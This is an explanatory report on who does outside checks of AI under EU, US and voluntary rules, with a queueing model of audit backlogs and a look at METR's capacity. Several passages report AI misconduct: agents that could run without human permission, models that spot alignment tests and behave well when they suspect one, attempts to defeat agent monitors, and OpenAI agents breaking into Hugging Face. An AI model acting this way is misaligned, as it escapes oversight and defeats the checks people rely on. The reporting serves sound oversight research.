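# Too much work for too few: auditors, domain experts and compute providers under AI governance duties

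## What outside checks do AI rules call for, and who does them?

AI governance is the laws, standards and company commitments that set terms for building and using artificial intelligence. A growing part of it relies on outsiders. European Union law requires independent assessment of certain AI products before sale, and in September 2026 six large American companies promised the White House that outside auditors or evaluators would examine their safety controls. Much of this work depends on three fairly small groups. Third-party auditors are independent organisations that check an AI developer's systems, practices or claims. Domain experts are specialists in a subject outside AI, such as virology or medicine, whose judgment a check needs. Compute providers are the companies and public bodies that rent out or allocate the computing power developers use to train and run AI models. Whether the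 checks happen, and to what standard, depends partly on whether these groups can handle the work the rules create.

A few weeks before releasing a new model, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) might let an evaluator (a third-party auditor that tests models) query it. The evaluator's staff might have the model try to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer network many times, with different instructions, then read the records of what it did and report how often it succeeded and how much help it needed. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, most outside evaluation of frontier models has been this kind of testing, done before deployment and through an external interface. Repeating the attempt with different instructions helps show how much the model's responses vary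 with the prompt. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to the Axios reporter Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations fail to measure this variation or how often a model writes software with security holes.

An evaluator's own staff cannot judge some of a model's answers. If the model explains why a virus culture failed and how to rescue it, a computer scientist can see that the explanation is fluent, but it takes a virologist to tell whether it would work in the lab. The virologist also has to decide whether the advice goes beyond standard textbooks, and whether a novice could follow it or would get stuck on a step the model left out. The result of the whole test may depend on a few dozen such judgments.

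The compute provider's task is different. A cloud company that rented out the chips can record who the customer was, how many chips ran and for how long, and anyone can use those figures to estimate the size of the training run. If each chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second and sustains 40% of that, 25,000 chips need roughly 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply to a model. Such a record can expose a large run that a developer never declared, but it doesn't show what the finished model can do.

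### Audit, evaluation and certification

People use these three words loosely, and the differences affect how much labour a rule creates.

An evaluation tests a model or system, and its finding applies to the version and conditions tested. An audit starts from a claim or standard and gathers evidence on whether the developer meets it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing of frontier developers as rigorous third-party verification of their safety and security claims, together with an assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Access covers the models, documents, logs and staff that an auditor may see, query or ask for. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a fixed set of requirements, made by a body whose judgement others have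 agreed to accept. Accreditation is an authority's recognition that the auditor itself is competent and independent.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone attack a power grid. An evaluator sends the model several thousand requests and reports how many it refused. An auditor would also want that figure, but would then check whether the version on sale is the one the evaluator tested, whether the filter meant to catch requests the model doesn't refuse is running for every customer, and who reads the filter's alerts at the weekend. A certifier compares the evidence with a list of requirements and issues or withholds a certificate.

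Real arrangements mix the three. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC. It pairs an established examination of a firm's controls, known as SOC 2, with a certificate for AI agents that depends on technical tests repeated every quarter. (Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the market's growth.)

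How long a finding stays valid also varies widely. Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate can last four or five years, depending on the type of system, though a substantial modification calls for a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about a frontier system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions fail. A rule based on that principle would create ongoing work for auditors, instead of the one job every few years that an ordinary certificate requires.

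### Why use outsiders at all?

The most familiar reason for outside checks is conflict of interest. A developer that finds a serious fault in its own model before release must weigh the fault against what it would lose by delaying, and the public sees only the outcome. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of other industries in which companies assessed themselves.

Publishing everything would be one answer to that, but some of what an assessor needs would also help attackers or competitors. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it lets outsiders in because it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work. It shows the material to evaluators, who act as trusted readers for people who cannot see it and then publish reasoned conclusions.

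Government inspectors could in principle do that reading, but Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on them alone, since governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and speed. Officials in Washington seem to agree about the expertise but draw a different conclusion. One White House official told Curi that the companies know the most about AI and understand what they are expected to do under the administration's voluntary framework, and Curi reports that the White House prefers that the industry police itself. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, replied in the same article that what the companies are doing is good but depends only on their goodwill.

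Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too, because the company being examined usually pays the auditor. Curi also cites critics who think the existing evaluators are too close to the developers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, worked on the investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models. That is probably true, but it also makes independent evaluators hard to find.

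AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, proposes conditions for independence. No frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluation organisation that works inside it, the organisation should do no other significant business with such companies, and no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Each of these conditions reduces the number of eligible evaluators. Accenture, which Anthropic names among its evaluators, is a consultancy that in December 2025 announced a partnership to bring Claude to business customers. Whether it would meet the open letter's conditions depends on whether that partnership counts as significant business.

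The same letter calls for each company to work with several evaluation organisations, so that a team with deep expertise covers each main area of risk. Brundage and colleagues count four such areas: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Six companies with one team for each area would need twenty-four teams. The conditions that make outside checking credible therefore reduce the supply of checkers while increasing demand for them. This doesn't justify dropping the conditions, but anyone who writes them into a rule should expect fewer eligible checkers than a list of firms offering AI audits would suggest.

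### The duties as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed binding rules. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, a list of categories that includes AI used in medical devices, recruitment and biometric identification. Before selling such a system, its provider, normally the developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets EU legal requirements. Only some of these assessments involve an outsider. Providers of recruitment, education and credit-scoring systems assess themselves. For biometric systems, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments) must take part if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards, or if no such standards exist. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the existing product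 law determines whether an outsider is involved, and the assessment it requires also covers the AI Act's requirements. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties.

General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, must evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but the Act does not specify who does the testing. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, which developers may sign as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The second applies if the developer searched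 early, for example with a public call open for twenty business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The drafters therefore foresaw a shortage of evaluators and chose to let releases go ahead with less outside evidence.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If a model may pose a systemic risk, panel members can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

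In the United States, binding AI law is mostly at state level and requires less outside checking than its reputation suggests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by reporting that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Two other California measures, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors, address who may do the checking and who supervises them.

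Congress has passed no general law of this kind. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and it would go further towards compulsory testing than any other pending bill. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current session closes in January 2027.

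| Rule | Who must act | What outsiders do | Does it bind? | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Provider | A notified body assesses the system where the law on that product requires an outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Provider | A notified body assesses some biometric systems; providers assess the other categories themselves | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
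| EU AI Act: scientific panel | European Commission and panel members | Alert the AI Office to systemic risks; evaluate models if the Commission appoints them | Developers must cooperate with the Commission's evaluations; alerts are at the panel's discretion | Legal basis for the panel since August 2025; alerts and evaluations since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Test the model alongside the developer's own staff, with two exceptions | Signing is voluntary; the duties in the Act behind it bind | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
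| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing compulsory; developers must disclose what use they make of outsiders | The disclosure binds | 1 January 2026 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Assess whether the company's controls work | No | Signed 29 September 2026; auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Developers of the most advanced systems | Support a federal testing programme with independent assessments | It would, if passed | Programme due within 90 days of enactment |

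No row gives compute providers a duty. A 2023 US executive order came closest, by calling for cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but the entry for it in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct. No row mentions virologists or doctors either. Domain experts are needed to help others meet their duties. A notified body needs someone who understands the medical device, and an evaluator testing for biological risk needs someone who understands the virus. A count of legal duties will therefore miss most of the work these rules create for domain experts.

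### The White House Accord

The newest of these commitments will put the most immediate pressure on evaluators of frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

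The companies agreed on deadlines, which the accord lacked, at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the same dates from the White House statement.

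The terms call for hiring an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so six companies will be agreeing the scope of an audit while those standards are still in draft. That need not cause trouble, since hiring comes before auditing. The job description has also changed. Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls work, which is an audit. The December statement refers instead to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous testing and could take far more people. As Stan notes, the terms also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

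Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that the companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

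With terms this loose, the December deadline alone is unlikely to exhaust the supply of auditors. Anthropic was already working with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October, and may not need to hire anyone new. A company in a hurry could sign a narrow contract with a general assurance firm. Pressure on the small group of specialist evaluators will depend on how many of the six companies want the deeper kind of examination, and on whether anyone outside the companies can insist on it.

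### Concentration and overload

A duty is concentrated when few actors hold it. Those actors are overloaded when demand for checks exceeds their capacity, which is the amount of checking they can do to the required standard in a given time. A concentrated duty may or may not overload the actors who hold it, but people who worry about AI auditing often infer a bottleneck from a short list of qualified evaluators.

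A hypothetical example shows the difference between concentrating a duty and overloading the people who do it. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and properly checking one model takes a qualified person 60 days. The checks would take 2,400 days a year, or twelve people working 200 days each. One organisation with fifteen such people could do all of this without being overloaded, though relying on a single organisation might be unwise for other reasons, such as its blind spots becoming everyone's. Now suppose the work is spread over thirty small firms, each of which can spare a qualified person for a quarter of the year. Together they supply the equivalent of seven and a half people, so more than a third of the work goes undone even though the duty is widely shared.

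Whether a group can keep up with its duties depends on the type of task as well as the number of actors. A handful of cloud companies provide a large share of rented computing, and they already meter customers' use for billing, so recording a big training run adds little work. Virologists are scattered over hundreds of universities and hospitals, and few have the time to spend weeks grading a model's answers and, for the most sensitive questions, the security clearance.

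Some checks fail to happen because evaluators lack access, even when there are enough evaluators to do the work. If an evaluator has staff ready to start but cannot see the developer's logs, adding a second evaluator with the same restriction would not help. The evaluator needs a contract or a law that gives it access to the logs.

The number of people needed also depends on the required standard of each check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, to AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and regard the two highest levels as not yet feasible. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on what the company says about itself, and a view of the whole organisation.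 If AAL-2 doubled the time per check in the example above, the work would need twenty-four people, and the organisation with fifteen would be overloaded even with no new developers, models or laws. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes systems that are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This also raises the days per check, since evaluators must keep building new tests before they can run any. A regulator or a company can relieve an overload on paper by accepting less thorough checks, and the number of completed audits would look the same.

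## How does a duty given to few actors become an overload?

An annual count of people and audits, like the one in which fifteen qualified people had enough work for twelve, leaves out timing. Developers finish models at irregular intervals, some audits overrun, and a team cannot use its idle weeks in March to serve a client who calls in June. Clients can therefore wait a long time even when auditors have enough hours for everyone over the year. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate how long.

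### The waiting-line model

The standard model is the M/M/c queue. Requests arrive at random and join a single line, and c identical servers take them in order. Each M stands for "memoryless", which means that the chance that a new request arrives this week, or that a job under way finishes this week, does not depend on how much time has already passed. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published the model's central formula in 1917, for telephone exchanges. In the version below, the servers are audit teams.

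- λ is the average number of audit requests per week.
- S is the average number of weeks one team spends on an audit.
- c is the number of teams.
- a = λS is the load, meaning the average number of teams the requests would keep busy.
- ρ = a/c is the utilisation, the share of the teams' working capacity already in use.

The Erlang C formula gives P, the probability that a new request finds every team busy. It has two ingredients:

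A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ))

P = B / (A + B)

(The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) Each term in A is the relative weight of a situation in which at least one team is free, and B collects all the situations in which none is. The mean wait W then follows, in the form that *Erlang Redux* (2020) gives:

W = P × S / (c × (1 − ρ))

Because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, the wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. Managers still want utilisation close to 100% because idle staff cost money, a dilemma that Mathijsen (2017) describes in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*. Above 100%, the wait has no stable average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that review AI output, explains that the backlog keeps growing for as long as requests exceed capacity.

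### An illustrative example with four teams

Suppose there are four audit teams, an audit takes four weeks on average, and requests arrive at random. If they were never idle, the teams would together finish 52 audits a year. At 90% utilisation the load a is 3.6, so A is 18.9, B is 70.0 and P is 0.79. The mean wait is 0.79 × 4 / (4 × 0.1), or about 8 weeks.

| Teams | Requests per year | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait before the audit starts |
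| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 36 | 70% | 43% | 1.4 weeks |
| 4 | 42 | 80% | 60% | 3 weeks |
| 4 | 47 | 90% | 79% | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 49 | 95% | 89% | 18 weeks |
| 5 | 49 | 76% | 48% | 1.6 weeks |

Going from 90% to 95% of capacity takes fewer than three extra audits a year but adds ten weeks to the average wait. Some clients wait much longer than the average. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) applies the same model to computer networks and derives the full distribution of waits. Its formula implies that at 95%, about one request in four would wait more than half a year.

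Adding a fifth team to handle the same 49 requests cuts the wait from 18 weeks to 1.6. If instead one of the four teams closes when utilisation is 80%, work arrives faster than the other three can finish it.

This sensitivity comes from the small number of teams. If forty teams shared a single queue at 95% utilisation, clients would wait about 1.3 weeks, because with forty audits under way one is usually about to end. Mathijsen's rule of thumb is to staff for the load plus a margin proportional to its square root. If the margin is half the square root, a load of 4 needs five teams and a load of 100 needs 105, so the margin is 25% of the load for the small group and only 5% for the large one. Larger groups still have the problem, though. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) compares groups of six, ten and fifteen physicians and finds the same sharp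 rise near full utilisation in each.

These figures assume that clients share one queue. If each of the four teams serves only its own clients, at the same 90% utilisation, the mean wait is about 36 weeks instead of 8. (With c = 1 the formula reduces to ρS/(1 − ρ), here 0.9 × 4 / 0.1.) Staffing is unchanged, but a client can now be stuck behind a long audit at one firm while another firm's team is idle.

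*Queuing with future information* (2012) cites a result that pooling even a small fraction of total capacity brings large benefits over full separation. But when demand exceeded capacity in the scenarios that *Chasing Tails* (2026) examines, separate lines usually did better, because too many people joined the shared line despite its length. That matters less for audits, since a developer with a legal duty to be audited can't skip the audit because the line is too long.

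### Where AI audits depart from the model

The model is too pessimistic in some ways. It assumes memoryless audit lengths, so with a four-week average, about one audit in five would end within a week and one in twenty would run past twelve. Contracts make real audits more regular, and if every audit took exactly four weeks, waits near full utilisation would be roughly half as long. Developers can also book ahead. Finally, the figures are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty would take years to reach an 18-week mean.

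Requests are also not independent of one another, and teams are not interchangeable, which makes the overload worse. A group that tests for cyberattacks can't stand in for one that tests for biological risk. Demand may also grow. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if demand grows at a compound rate and capacity does not, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of requests that reviewers accept falls towards zero. For example, if demand starts equal to capacity and doubles each year while capacity stays fixed, reviewers can accept half of the requests after one year and a quarter after two.

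So the weeks in the table are not a forecast of the real market, but they would still rise steeply near full utilisation under most changes to the assumptions.

The formula also assumes that the work an audit needs is fixed and that clients wait as long as it takes, and these two assumptions matter more than the rest. In practice, a developer with a launch date will not wait eighteen weeks, and auditors have some say over how much work they do. *One at a Time?* (2026), a study of how emergency doctors pick up patients, points to research on services in which workers choose how much effort to give each task.

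### When the release date is fixed

Suppose the four teams receive 65 requests in a year. The work takes 260 team-weeks, and they have 208. If launches could wait for audits, the backlog would grow by 13 audits a year and everyone would notice. When launches can't wait, the teams can test each model for 3.2 weeks instead of four, drop a fifth of the questions, or test 52 models properly and leave 13 untested. The shortfall is still 52 team-weeks, but there is no backlog to measure it by.

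Audit teams become hard to book well before demand exceeds capacity. Suppose a developer requests a four-week audit eight weeks before launch, so a team must be free within four weeks. In the model, the chance that no team will be free in time is 13% at 70% utilisation, 27% at 80%, 53% at 90% and 73% at 95%. These figures assume that only this developer holds to its launch date, while the others wait for a full audit. If every developer held to its launch date, some audits would be cut short, which would free teams sooner and reduce the waits.

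Four weeks is a realistic testing period for frontier models. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks. With more time, they argue, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in the tests and run them again, and so are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. But longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and can disturb its release schedule. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators often worked on the final version of a model, shortly before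 release. This also limits the time available, because testing can't start until that version exists.

A check can also be short or narrow because the auditor's access was limited, so its length or scope alone does not prove overload. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. These were limits on access. To distinguish such limits from a shortage of staff, one would have to know whether the auditor had people free to do more and whether the developer would have let them.

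Skipped checks and rushed checks also do different kinds of damage. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated AI agents that allocate scarce resources while an auditor looks for biased decisions. Limiting the auditor to one review per turn cut the share of cases reviewed from 100% to 65.6%. Among the cases it did review, it caught bias about as often as before (85.7%, against 81.6% without the limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Putting the riskiest cases first recovered most of the lost coverage. The simulation limited the number of reviews but not the effort spent on each, so the result is reassuring only for auditors who can turn work away. An auditor who must sign off every model by launch day has to spend less effort on each one. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking the impossible of auditors encourages this kind of corner-cutting.

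A rule could fix the length of testing and let the deployment date move. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that no developer may use a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after it files the model's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. This would protect time for testing, but the period starts at filing, so if the developer relied on busy outside testers, much of it could pass before they began.

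### What makes the overload worse

Clustered releases can overload auditors who have enough capacity for the year's total. Suppose there are four audit teams, and eight developers request a four-week audit in the same week. Four of the developers have to wait four weeks, even though the eight audits would fill only about 60% of the teams' time over a quarter. If the launches are four weeks away, those four developers get no audit before launch. Competition between developers can cluster releases, and so can regulators. For example, all six signatories of the White House Accord have the same deadline for hiring an auditor.

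The same people can also be counted more than once when capacity is measured. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the four organisations that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November. One is METR, which had published an assessment of Anthropic earlier that month. OpenAI presents its agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Each company can truthfully name a qualified evaluator, but adding up evaluators company by company counts METR's staff twice, even though the same staff would have to respond if both companies had urgent questions in the same week.

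Security vetting limits who can step in. The EU code asks developers to run background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access to a model's unreleased parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), and to limit how many people have the least restricted access to them. Work on classified subjects also requires a government clearance, which can take months. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that if applications for identity checks arrive faster than officials can process them, a second line forms in front of the first, and the same is true of vetting. The developer's own staff can be another bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues observe that the people who know how to set up secure access for outsiders may not have time to do it.

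Training is slow, and at first it reduces capacity. The code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate and three years of relevant work, so a firm that notices a shortage in January won't have trained enough people to end it by June. Brundage and colleagues expect much of the learning to happen on the job, so experienced auditors must supervise it. In the four-team example at 90% utilisation, if one team gives half its time to trainees, the remaining capacity is 3.5 teams against a load of 3.6, and this year's queue would keep growing while the firm trained people for next year.

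If clients can't change auditor, each auditor has its own queue instead of sharing one with the others. Brundage and colleagues say that access to non-public information is arranged through bespoke contracts, and a replacement auditor would have to negotiate its own, pass the security checks and learn the developer's systems. Some of this rigidity is deliberate. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and such terms could delay an honest client whose auditor is full. In the example, the wait rises from 8 weeks to 36 if no client can switch.

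### The case for few auditors

One good reason to keep the group small anyway is that few developers need this kind of audit. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight leading ones. If each released four models a year and each model needed one four-week audit, four teams would be busy about 62% of the time and the mean wait would be under a week. But if each model needed a separate four-week test for each of the four risk areas that Brundage and colleagues list, the same teams would face nearly two and a half times the work they could do.

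Skill also builds up with repetition. An evaluator that tested a developer's previous model already has the software, knows whom to ask and has seen what went wrong in the last round of tests. Near full utilisation, even small reductions in audit time shorten waits considerably. If experience cut the average audit from 4 weeks to 3.5, the mean wait for four teams facing 49 requests a year would fall from 18 weeks to 3.4. If newcomers take longer per audit, spreading the same work over them could cancel the benefit of having more evaluators.

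Secrecy is the argument developers press hardest, and it has merit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The risk of a leak grows with every additional auditor who sees such material.

How far this justifies a small group depends on what the audit is for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. More queries and a larger network helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer that substitutes a model's answer to one input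 for its answer to another. The fairness and substitution tests used small models built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that a large pool of auditors with little access could take on fairness work, leaving the few trusted teams for checks that need the internals.

Sharing auditors among developers keeps waits short, but it can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A separate team for each developer would prevent that but would mean the 36-week wait. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of the risk with non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and rooms where auditors read documents on site. If they are right, developers can share auditors and still protect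 their secrets, as long as the developers have the staff to run those safeguards.

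## Can the evaluators of frontier models keep up?

The waiting-line example simplified by assuming four interchangeable teams, but the real group of evaluators is also small. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the better-known evaluators, signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Some governments run their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's workload is the easiest to examine because METR publicly lists its assessments and has disclosed how much donors promised it. It has also run pilot risk assessments with five large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon).

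### METR's staff, money and output

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but she could not find enough suitable people, even when offering salaries of up to $503,000.

METR's fundraising bears out the part about money, which seems to be arriving faster than METR can turn it into qualified staff. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By 14 August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors may spread those payments over several years, and some of the money is for newer work, such as investigating incidents.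 Even so, at the highest advertised salary, $71 million would pay for about 140 person-years, or four years of work by a staff of 35. METR does manage to hire, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes recruiting an experienced chief operating officer and researchers from top doctoral programmes, and moving some contractors into full-time jobs.

Between March and November 2026, METR published eleven assessments of particular developers or their models, some of them with other organisations.

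| Type of assessment | Number | Developers covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of a model before release | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Review of a developer's own risk report | 4 | Anthropic |
| Attempt to defeat the systems that monitor a developer's AI agents | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Risk assessment across several developers | 1 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Investigation of an incident | 1 | OpenAI |
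| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up a developer's research | 1 | Anthropic |

Seven of the eleven assessments concern Anthropic alone and three concern OpenAI alone. Google and Meta appear only in the joint assessment. Nvidia and SpaceX, which also signed the White House Accord, appear in none.

If the six signatories each released four models a year, METR's two pre-release tests in a year would cover one release in twelve. But METR is partly moving away from such tests by choice. It considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) than assessing one model at release.

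METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial of that approach. METR asked whether AI agents working inside four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. It studied the companies' most capable internal models, using six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), eight open-ended challenges and private information about how the companies use and monitor their agents. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start running this way on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from a company that was actively looking for it. Assessing six companies twice a year would take twelve assessments, compared with twenty-four tests of individual models. METR could also schedule the assessments away from launch dates, which would ease the crowding when releases cluster. But each assessment examines much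 more than a model test does, so the total work might not fall.

METR's reviews also take time to appear. It published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A review that comes out two or three months after the report may therefore describe models that newer ones have already surpassed. Some of the delay may come from negotiations over what METR can publish, so the delay alone is weak evidence of a staff shortage. The measurements also require many people. The update by Kinniment and colleagues names eleven contributors, equal to almost a third of METR's August headcount.

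*The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Barnes called METR and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced". She said they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to read and answer developers' safety claims. They also had to run the evaluations that companies and governments asked for, while still working out how to assess the risks of more capable systems.

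Governments add to the demand for evaluators as well as helping to meet it. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium attached to the US standards agency, NIST. A regulator that steps in because a developer's outside evaluators had too much work may turn to the same evaluators.

### Less time, and tests that cost more to build

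In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped the number of requests on it. They soon reached the cap and could not finish a large evaluation before launch.

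Adding evaluators can make each evaluation worse if they share a cap on test runs. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 runs a day for a week, and a thorough evaluation takes 5,000. A single evaluator would finish in five days. Three evaluators sharing the runs equally would get about 2,300 each, less than half of what they need, however many staff they had. They could avoid some duplication by dividing up the subjects, but they would still have only 7,000 runs between them. For all three to do thorough evaluations, the developer would have to raise the cap or allow more than a week.

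Tests are becoming more expensive to build. Many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of one such benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where governments also bid. For a benchmark with fifty flaws, the information alone would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. The upper figure is what METR thought one of its main lines of work could use in a year.

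Evaluators must also contend with models that recognise tests. In a project listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a trap will pass a badly disguised alignment test. Evaluators therefore have to spend more time making the setting convincing or looking for signs that the model recognised the test, and only part of that work can be done with a bigger computing budget.

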